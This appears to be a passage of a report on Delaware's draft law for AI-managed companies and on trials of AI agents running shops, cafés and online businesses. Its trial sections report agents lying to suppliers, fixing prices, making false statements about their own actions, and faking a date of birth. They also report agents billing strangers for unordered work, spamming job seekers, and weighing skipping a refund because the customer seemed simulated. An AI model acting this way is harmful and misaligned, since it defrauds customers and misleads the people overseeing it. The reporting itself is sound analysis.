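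New firms would still need customers, credit, suppliers and sometimes licences. More firms might not mean more demand, since app developers released more apps without increasing total usage. Firms also had to learn by experiment how best to use electricity, so even a new factory could not start with a layout that nobody had yet thought of. AI-run firms would probably spread first in trades like online retail, where an agent can try many arrangements cheaply.

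Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI does what people want, because of the consequences for human dignity and democracy. He thinks this future can be prevented, but that doing so will take policy and politics. That gives opponents of regulating by milestones a reason to watch for AI managers, since lawmakers would find it easier to restrict them while there were few. Delaware's draft law on companies managed by an AI agent brings closer the decision about whether to restrict them.

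## Delaware's proposal for companies managed by an AI agent

Lawmakers can avoid much of the argument about how capable an AI is by attaching legal duties to the job someone gives it. A restaurant needs a food licence regardless of its cook's skill. Similarly, a firm would take on certain duties the day it put an AI in charge, however well the AI managed it.

Delaware's proposal to regulate AI managers in this way stems from a gap in company law. "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", a 2023 essay in *Science*, argued that the laws of several American states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. The essay was written by Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work. The obvious legal form for such a company is a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called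 members, do not normally have to pay its debts. According to The Conversation, several states do not require people to oversee an LLC's operations, and in some states an LLC can end up with no human members, for example because they have all died.

Such a company would still have to obey the law. An article on Technical.ly points out that courts could order it to pay damages or to stop doing something, and that it would have a reason to buy liability insurance because other businesses usually insist on it. But the law doesn't clearly forbid or allow an AI-run LLC, so its owner could not be sure how a court would treat it. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how a law clinic looked for a firmer legal basis by exploring whether an AI could be the managing member of a type of Wyoming company meant for blockchain networks.

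Delaware would settle the matter for a small number of companies by naming AI agents as managers in its law. Nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, have their legal home in the state, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). In July 2025, the state announced an AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected firms are exempt from some rules for a limited time (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). A state committee then studied the subject for about a year and proposed a bill in June 2026. As of 19 November, the bill was still a draft and nobody had introduced it in the legislature.

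### Who could manage and own the company

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose manager is an AI agent. It defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". This is close to Schuett's advice to define a system by a few concrete elements, but the definition doesn't require any level of ability. It would cover a model that can negotiate a lease and, arguably, a simple program that reorders stock and changes prices by fixed rules.

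A committee would decide which applicants to admit. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. They would check that an applicant understood what it was testing and had a sufficient plan to monitor and end the test while protecting the businesses it dealt with. The applicant would also have to swear that it could shut the agent down. The committee could reject a clearly incompetent agent on these grounds, but the draft sets no standard of competence for agents.

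The owner could also replace the agent's model during the trial. Each AIC's operating agreement, an internal document, has to summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training. If a new model made the summary wrong, the owner would have to correct it, but the draft does not expressly require a new application. A company might therefore finish the trial with a much more capable agent than it started with, unless the committee made approval of upgrades a condition of entry.

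An AIC has exactly one member. The company-law part of the draft would allow the member to be an individual, but the sandbox part admits only entities formed in Delaware, so during the trial an individual would first have to set up a company. An AIC cannot own another AIC, which prevents a chain of companies that own and manage one another with no person involved.

### Capital, records and presumed knowledge

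The member has to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means that the company meets five conditions:

- It is able to stay in business.
- It has enough capital for the kind of business it does.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets are greater than its debts, including possible future ones, plus a minimum capital amount.
- It holds at least the minimum capital amount in cash or in securities that it can quickly turn into cash.

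The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft contains no figure. A minimum of $10,000 would exclude almost no one, while $5 million would exclude most small firms.

The agent must document every action in a signed record. The member must keep the trial's records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial. In a dispute, a court could therefore see what the agent had read before it made a promise, which is often hard to establish about a human manager.

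Courts would also presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. If an agent sold a desk lamp that overheats, and its training data included a safety report on that lamp, the court would presume that the company knew of the danger. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. Gervais and Nay, quoted by the law firm Jones Walker, have argued elsewhere that the law can assign intent in this way without treating an AI as a person.

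The presumption about knowledge indirectly makes the agent's capability matter again. A stronger model can infer more from the same data, so a company that upgraded its agent would be responsible for knowing more. A court might find it hard to limit what the company is presumed to know, since nobody can list everything a large model could derive from its training.

Before dealing with another business, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has liability protection, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity and not an individual. Read literally, this would exclude a shop like Andon Market, which sells to individual walk-in customers.

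The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary chose, would run the programme and could suspend a company at once on reasonable grounds to believe that its member was breaking the law, harming residents or going beyond the approved test. The same official could order the company dissolved. The member could appeal to the committee but not to a court. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles business disputes, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or had gone 30 days without an AI agent. The member would have to manage the company during that gap, but could not keep it running by replacing the AI with a person.

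### A retailer that owes more than it holds

Suppose the minimum capital amount is $50,000. A Delaware LLC forms an AIC to sell office chairs to other firms and puts in $150,000 in cash. The agent buys a large batch of chairs, partly on credit, and many of them break. A year later the AIC has cash and stock worth $70,000. It owes $1,000 to Delaware for the annual tax on AICs, $59,000 to the manufacturer and $90,000 to customers, for a total of $150,000.

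The AIC pays first, from its own assets. The draft ranks the state's tax ahead of other debts in an insolvency, which leaves $69,000 to cover the remaining $149,000 of debt. If the other creditors rank equally and closing the company costs nothing, each gets about 46% of what it is owed.

In an ordinary LLC the owner could usually stop there, having lost only the money it put in. The member of an AIC also has a duty to keep the company adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. To meet the fourth condition, the member would have to add just over:

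$150,000 + $50,000 − $70,000 = $130,000

With that money the AIC could pay everyone in full and return the remaining $50,000 to the member when it closed. The member would have lost a further $80,000, the amount by which the company's debts exceeded its assets. The draft also makes an AIC's debts "solely" its own. This is technically compatible with the member's duty to contribute, because the member owes the money to the company and not to the customers, but the member loses as much as if it had paid the debts itself. A court might have to decide whether a member could escape the duty by dissolving the company at the first sign of trouble.

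This duty is worth only as much as the member can pay. If the LLC has $10,000 left, the creditors share $79,000 and get about 53 cents on the dollar. The LLC's owners also have limited liability. An applicant must show that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft's continuing duty concerns the AIC's capital, not the member's.

The member can also become liable in other ways:

- **Too little capital at the time.** Creditors may argue that the AIC was merely the member's tool or agent. The draft blocks this argument only if the AIC was adequately capitalized when the disputed act took place. If the company ran short in June, a customer who bought a faulty chair in March could not rely on the argument, but one who bought a chair in July could try.
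- **Improper withdrawals.** If the member took out $40,000 when it knew the capital rules allowed only $15,000, it would owe the company $25,000.
- **Fraud or deliberate lawbreaking.** The member is liable if it used the AIC for either, even if the AIC had plenty of capital.
- **Business outside the stated purpose.** The member is liable if it allowed the chair company to start selling, say, electric heaters when it knew or should have known that this was outside the company's purpose. Since the member can read all the company's records, it would have trouble claiming that it had no way to find out.

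The hardest case is an agent that starts lying on its own. If it told customers that the chairs had passed a safety test, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC knew the truth and meant to deceive. But the member's ownership alone would not count as using the company to commit fraud. The customers could sue the AIC and perhaps enforce the member's duty to add capital, but the member would probably not be directly liable for the lie. This rule could benefit an owner who wants a profitable agent and doesn't ask how it makes its sales.

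### The case for a legal form

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for the bill in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The two think attempts to ban AI-run companies would fail, so the law should give these companies a legal form that makes their conduct visible and provides "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If the United States offers no lawful way to run them, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They point out that the modern corporation was also controversial when it was new.

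Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee, made a similar case for acting now. Spotlight Delaware reports that he said the investment bank Morgan Stanley, for example, was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when such agents went wrong.

It can be hard to identify the responsible agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical group of systems working together, including 18 copies of one company's model, some modules from another company and several smaller models, and raises the question of how many agents it contains. Someone who lost money to the group might not know which agent to sue. An AIC would give them one company to sue, however many models made its decisions.

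However, an ordinary LLC or any existing firm that used an agent would also provide a defendant. The AIC would add the capital, the records and the disclosures, but only for companies that volunteered, because the draft does not stop anyone from putting an agent in charge of an ordinary LLC. The argument about offshore companies has the same weakness, since a person who wants to run an anonymous business beyond the reach of any court is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

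John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's main drafter, said the incentive to volunteer is the protection from liability, which he compared to the protection that any LLC gives its owners. Applicants could also ask for exemptions from particular state rules, though the agency in charge of a rule could refuse. Callahan and another committee member told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which exemptions companies would want.

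The bill's supporters have their own interests in it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe Norm Ai as leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry's involvement. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, puts Norm Ai's value at $1.2 billion in June 2026. Norm Ai sells compliance software, so it could gain customers from a law that made firms document everything their agents did. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that fees from a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state, which already gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees. Her office would also run the programme and set the minimum capital. A low minimum would attract more companies and bring in more fees, but creditors would bear the extra risk.

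### Objections from Congress and from lawyers

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to ask for documents about the proposal. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he wanted details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and that he warned his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives. He feared that the owners or funders of such a company might not be held accountable for harm its AI manager caused. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee also complained of a "lack of transparency".

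Meyer's office replied only that it was reviewing the letter. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez had already answered part of the objection by noting that consumer-protection and criminal law would apply in full and that members would lose their protection if they used an AIC for fraud. That answer covers an owner who misuses an agent, but it is weaker when the agent misbehaves and the owner just collects the profits.

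Lawyers disagree about whether the protection is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called it too generous and said its supporters had not justified it well enough. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, who writes for The Business Law Prof Blog, questioned whether an AIC would give owners the protection its supporters intend. The chair company example suggests both worries could be justified. A wealthy member might have to cover all of an AIC's losses, which would make the protection worth little, while a member with almost no assets could leave customers and suppliers with most of the losses. Requiring every AIC to carry insurance would make the outcome depend less on its members' wealth, but the draft only permits insurance.

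John Jenkins himself asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The draft rules out only banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do this in the real world. The committee could refuse such an application, and federal nuclear law would still apply. But capital rules are a poor safeguard against a disaster that would cost far more than any company's capital, and supporters of thresholds on dangerous capabilities worry mainly about disasters of that size.

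### Duties that begin on the day of appointment

A rule based on an agent's role does not depend on a forecast, so Delaware could apply the same rule to a clumsy agent in 2027 and a superb one in 2030. The duties would also begin while AI managers were still rare and often bad at the job, which is when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control. Officials would learn from small failures, and because the law would expire, they could drop the idea before many people depended on it.

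But the bill would create no duties for a very capable model kept inside the company that built it. A rule based on an AI's role also depends on how owners describe their arrangements. An owner who wanted to avoid a compulsory version of the bill could hire someone to approve the agent's decisions each morning without reading them, and then claim routine human supervision. Officials would have to find out who was really making the decisions, which is harder than checking the manager's name on a form.

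Delaware's trial could show other governments how AI managers behave, but much of the evidence would stay private. Records that companies gave the state would be exempt from public-records requests, although officials could share them with other regulators. The committee could publish interim results and would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test's end.

That report could arrive after the law expires. The programme would have to start within six months of the bill becoming law and could run for 30 months, with each test lasting up to 24. The law would expire after 36 months. If the programme started as late as possible and a test ran until the programme's last day, the report might not be due until month 42. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators "a full record for deciding how to legislate", but legislators might have to decide whether to extend the law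 without the final report, which could come six months later.

Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the bill until 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members elected to each house. If it became law at the end of June 2027, the first AICs could be trading by early 2028, and the programme could run until the middle of 2030.

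## How well AI systems run businesses today

Delaware's draft would let a company appoint an AI manager without showing that the agent can manage a business. The evidence on whether agents can do so comes from a handful of trials, most of them small and most involving one company, Andon Labs. Agents have made large profits in a simulated market and learned to run an office vending machine fairly well, but they have lost money in nearly every other real business so far.

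### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and took requests from staff over Slack. It kept notes on things like cash flow because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

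Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the agent never had to deal with an outside supplier.

The shop lost money anyway. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and said it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March, it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never determined why this happened.

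Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report from that December, describes a second phase in which loss-making weeks became rare. Several things had changed:

- **Model:** Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- **Tools:** Claudius gained a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost.
- **Procedures:** New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before it gave a quote.
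- **Roles:** A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, and a third designed custom clothing and other merchandise.
- **Customers:** Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

Nobody ran a shop with only the model or only the tools changed, so it is impossible to say how much each change contributed. Anthropic also adjusted the set-up throughout. The company thinks the procedures were among the most effective changes, which suggests that a good harness can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. But a shop will also make more money if its customers stop haggling, even if its manager has not improved.

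Cash, the chief executive, probably helped least. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they tended to miss the same things. Both were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

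Claudius still had to check with a person before paying for anything, and staff regularly had to get it out of awkward deals. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that agents made all the business decisions, while staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee. By June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson was satisfied with the results. He said of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). He gave no profit figures for a similar machine run by a human, so the comparison is only his impression.

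A test at Fortune around the same time went less well. About 25 journalists sent requests to an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived barely in time.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, where it can give every model the same task. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged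 over five runs.

These were the leading models in late September 2026:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, and the record had been rising by about $822 a month.

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31, and even the tenth model on the list did so by more than 14. Suleyman's test requires a factor of ten. By that ratio alone, several models have already passed in simulation, though they had a year instead of a few months and far less money to invest.

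The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. An agent produces 60 to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) during the year, which would cost $1,200 to $2,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million. GPT-6 Astra's balance would easily cover this, but in a real business it would be one of the largest expenses.

Some agents also earned their scores in ways that would be illegal in a real market. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Claude models lied to suppliers, made up quotes from competitors and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other companies' models did. GPT-5.5 won a round of the test's competitive version simply by charging less. Claude Opus 5, second in the table, also "lied and colluded", according to a TechCrunch post that LampLighter (2026) reproduced in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*. A high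 balance can therefore show that an agent is good at making money, but not that it could pass the 2026 version of Suleyman's test, which requires the money to be made legally.

Models may also behave differently because they can identify the market as simulated. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), a summary of a talk by Andon Labs, describes an agent that considered skipping a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. The simulation cannot show whether the agent would have refunded a real customer.

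### Andon Market

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the agent Luna manages, opened in April 2026. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely. By an early count, the shop had made about $2,000 in sales and spent about $15,000 on stock. In mid-August it had still not made a profit, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September and found, according to the headline in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

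Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the shop's rent at $7,500 a month, which makes a profit hard to reach. If stock costs half its sale price, the shop needs $15,000 in monthly sales to cover the rent, and more to pay two full-time staff. Andon Labs signed the lease before Luna decided what to sell, so part of the loss may be due to the premises. A human manager might also have failed in the same shop, but Andon Labs has not tried using one there.

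Many early visitors also came because of the AI, so even the shop's low sales may overstate how well Luna chose the stock. In *On Running a Real Business*, an account from the shop's thirteenth day, Luna acknowledged that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The founders told Observer that they wanted to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold, and that they had no plans for a chain of shops.

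Luna has made mistakes with staff as well as stock. Scheduling errors closed the shop for three days in a row. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna made false statements about its actions, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

In August 2026 an employee lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) called this the first time an AI had fired a human, but in Stan's account Luna played a smaller part. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal,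 which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, was a capable administrator. It arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired the baristas. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg.

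Mona was much worse at ordering. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits among its orders for one tiny café. Mona also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, as Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. On some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order fell outside the window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

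Mona was also difficult to work for. A barista quoted in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop* said the pay was good, but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to buy things with his own money. Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if Mona had set the pay too low.

Within a few weeks the café had taken in more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone to one-time set-up costs. ZenML reports a loss of about $6,000 over several months under Gemini, which presumably excludes some of those costs.

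Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with one of OpenAI's GPT models. GPT was much harder to manipulate than Gemini, which had often agreed to absurd requests, such as a 99% discount. But GPT also turned down an influencer with 17,000 followers who offered to promote the café in return for free items. When asked about the opening hours, it defended them by saying that sales were highest when the café was open, which would be true whatever the hours were. The two models' profits are hard to compare because Gemini ran the café during its launch, when press coverage brought in unusually many customers.

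### Make Me a Million-Bench

The real-money trial closest to Suleyman's test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think of their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026) sets out the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser, email and web hosting. The agents could not approach strangers to make sales. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and offer something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

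All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 agents, and Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally.

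The ranking is therefore a poor guide to business ability. Fable's business, which printed same-day funeral programmes, brought in $338 from two sales but lost $503, the worst result of all. Exhibit Volume, one of Astra's businesses, sold nothing and lost $18. A human investor would probably be more interested in the funeral-programme business, because it had found something people would pay for.

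Fable's main difficulty was the cost of finding customers. Its five businesses lost $1,013 and took $698, so they must have spent about $1,711, or roughly $2.45 for every dollar of sales. All the sales came through Google advertisements. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At that rate, with the same spending and the same average sale, revenue would have been:

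$698 × 4 / 1.7 ≈ $1,642

The five businesses together would have lost only about $69. This estimate is rough because Fable made just 11 sales, and more orders would have cost more to fulfil. But it suggests that the gap between Fable and breaking even was about the same as the gap between an ordinary seller and a bad one, which fits Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close.

The contest gave agents a hundredth of the capital in Suleyman's test, and three days instead of a few months. Three days is too short for customers to return or recommend a business to friends, and the holiday season may have distorted demand. The results therefore do not show how the same agents would do with $100,000 and half a year, although nothing in them suggests a tenfold return. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

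People were also somewhat involved. The rules allowed no human help in running the businesses, but agents could file requests for it, and Astra filed 21. It refused, for example, to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon did more on its own, but it twice entered a false date of birth on a form and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false date of birth. A regulator who counted only hours of human help would rate Neon the most autonomous of the three and would not see that it achieved some of that autonomy by lying.

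### Trials and platforms outside Andon Labs

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial that did not involve Andon Labs. Seven models each received $300, a computer, an email address and instructions to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself.

Their attempts did some harm. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to review people's software. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent invoices instead, because the payment company Stripe would deliver those. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and repeatedly sent them advertisements for a CV-writing service. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. Most of the other agents were idle much of the time, one for over 40 hours in a row.

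The agents spent about $360 on transactions and about $2,800 on computation to run the models. At that ratio, even a modestly successful shop would lose money. Computation will probably get cheaper, but trials that leave out its cost make agents look closer to profitability than they are.

An agent that takes over an existing business does not have to think of a product. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a live iPhone app to grow for 24 hours. The agent made some sound changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue.

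Companies have also begun to sell AI management as a service. The newsletter The Next New Thing describes Polsia, a platform whose agents launch and run businesses for $50 a month. Founders bring the idea, pay for the advertising and make some of the key decisions. Polsia collects subscription fees even if their businesses never make a sale, so its growth is weak evidence that its agents can run a company.

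Andon Labs has a similar interest. It built Pion, the platform that hosted Make Me a Million-Bench, for its own experiments, and announced in September 2026 that it was opening the platform to others. Its main business, according to Sources, is testing models for AI companies before release. It gains platform customers if people think agents can almost run a firm, and testing customers if people think agents are unpredictable. It has published many embarrassing failures, which counts in its favour. Petersson's forecasts deserve more caution. He told Fortune that AI was "zero years" from running a vending business, perhaps two from running something like Walmart and perhaps five from running health care. Andon Labs had little evidence for the Walmart forecast, since it had yet to make a profit from one gift shop.

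### What the simulation leaves out

The same kind of model can multiply its money by 31 in a simulation and fail to sell anything in a real market. Part of the reason is that the simulated machine's location costs $2 a day, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. A simulated agent can therefore survive months of small mistakes that would close a real shop.

A bigger difference is that agents in simulations don't have to attract customers. In Vending-Bench 2, demand depends on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week, and an agent that stocks sensible products at sensible prices will sell them. Agents running office vending machines have a similar advantage because their customers already work in the building. In the other real trials, agents had to give strangers a reason to buy, and most failed to do so. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial attracted a total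 of 11 genuine visitors.

Real customers also look for weaknesses. The simulation has dishonest suppliers, but Andon Labs had to write their tricks in advance, whereas the customers who won the PlayStation came up with their own. People learn from one another what an agent will agree to, so a weakness that leads to one discount in the first week could lead to hundreds by the fourth.

The simulation also leaves out the main strategic choice, because the business is already set as a vending machine. Luna had to decide what sort of shop San Francisco needed, and chose one with many candles. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, said Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but that "something more strategic" might be missing. The agents that ran Andon Labs' internet radio stations had the same trouble with money. They found sponsors, then spent the income on new songs almost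 as soon as it arrived.

Managers of real businesses have to recognize when a law applies and obey it. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. Mona's late-night messages went against Swedish working practice. A simulation that scores only the bank balance gives an agent no reason to learn such laws and practices.

Andon Labs has developed a partial remedy called digital clones. It copies the state of an agent in a real business, including its real emails and sales, and continues from that point in a simulation. The agent has little reason at first to suspect a change, and researchers can run the same situation many times. For instance, they could copy Luna on the day its employee was late for the tenth time and count how often Luna remembered the attendance policy. But after the first few messages the customers are simulated, so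 a clone is better for studying single decisions than for predicting a year's profit.

### Whether running a business requires general intelligence

AI that can run a business is an early warning of AGI only if running a business doesn't require most of the abilities that make up general intelligence.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than the older Opus 4.7. According to ZenML, Anthropic had removed part of the training designed to teach business skills. This is some of the best evidence that running a business is a narrow skill, because if general ability were enough, the newer model should have done at least as well. Developers can apparently train a model directly in a good part of what the simulation measures, as they would train it to play chess. But the two models may have differed in other ways, and nobody has shown that the same training would keep a real shop solvent.

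The failures in real businesses look more general, because they involve abilities that would matter just as much in a hospital or a law firm. Luna had the attendance policy stored and found it as soon as someone told it to look, but it failed to check its notes unprompted. Mona forgot its own orders, Claudius gave in to pressure from customers, and GPT drew the wrong conclusion from the café's sales. Memory, social understanding and sound reasoning about causes are among the abilities that researchers such as Burnell and colleagues want to measure in any general system.

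These failures don't prove that running a business requires general intelligence. Someone who thinks it is a narrow skill could argue that nobody has trained these models properly for the job, and that better reminders would have been enough for Luna. Project Vend's procedures give this argument some support. Mona and Luna also ran on weaker models than the best available by the end of 2026.

How well AI runs a business probably depends on the business. Petersson told Fortune that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs. Restocking a machine for people who already work in the building takes few skills, and agents seem to have most of them. Running a café also involves dealing with staff, inspectors, fresh food and customers who ask for a 99% discount. On this evidence, "AI that can run a business" covers several milestones. AI may already have reached the easiest, while the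 hardest could be close to AGI.

An experiment could settle much of the dispute. A developer would train two versions of one model, identical except that one received intensive training in business. Each version would use the same harness to run a few dozen small businesses for a year, some in trades that the training covered and some in trades that it did not. Experienced human managers would run similar businesses over the same year, and both versions would take a full set of tests of general ability. New models tend to improve at business and at everything else together, so waiting for better models would not separate the two explanations.

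Suppose the trained version kept most of its businesses solvent, even in unfamiliar trades, but still scored below the median adult on learning, memory and social understanding. Running a business would then be a narrow enough skill to arrive before AGI. If training raised its score in the simulation but made little difference in real shops, and later models succeeded only as those general abilities improved, the milestone would give governments little or no warning of AGI. If the trained version succeeded only in the trades it had trained for, that would suggest agents will take over one line of business at a time.

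## Who can say that a milestone has been reached

Even if everyone agreed about how well AI runs businesses, someone would still need the authority to declare that it had reached a milestone. People arguing about AGI have rarely had to settle who should have that authority, because little depended on the answer. The main exception was a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which the arrival of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights and some of OpenAI's payments.

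### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and late 2025. Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and observers saw this power as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The worry was reasonable, since the question was vague and OpenAI had a large financial interest in the answer.

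The companies reportedly tried to make the question less vague by agreeing to define AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit (The Information, quoted in Willison, 2026). They have confirmed that their contract contained a definition, but they did not give it in their announcements of October 2025, February 2026 or April 2026.

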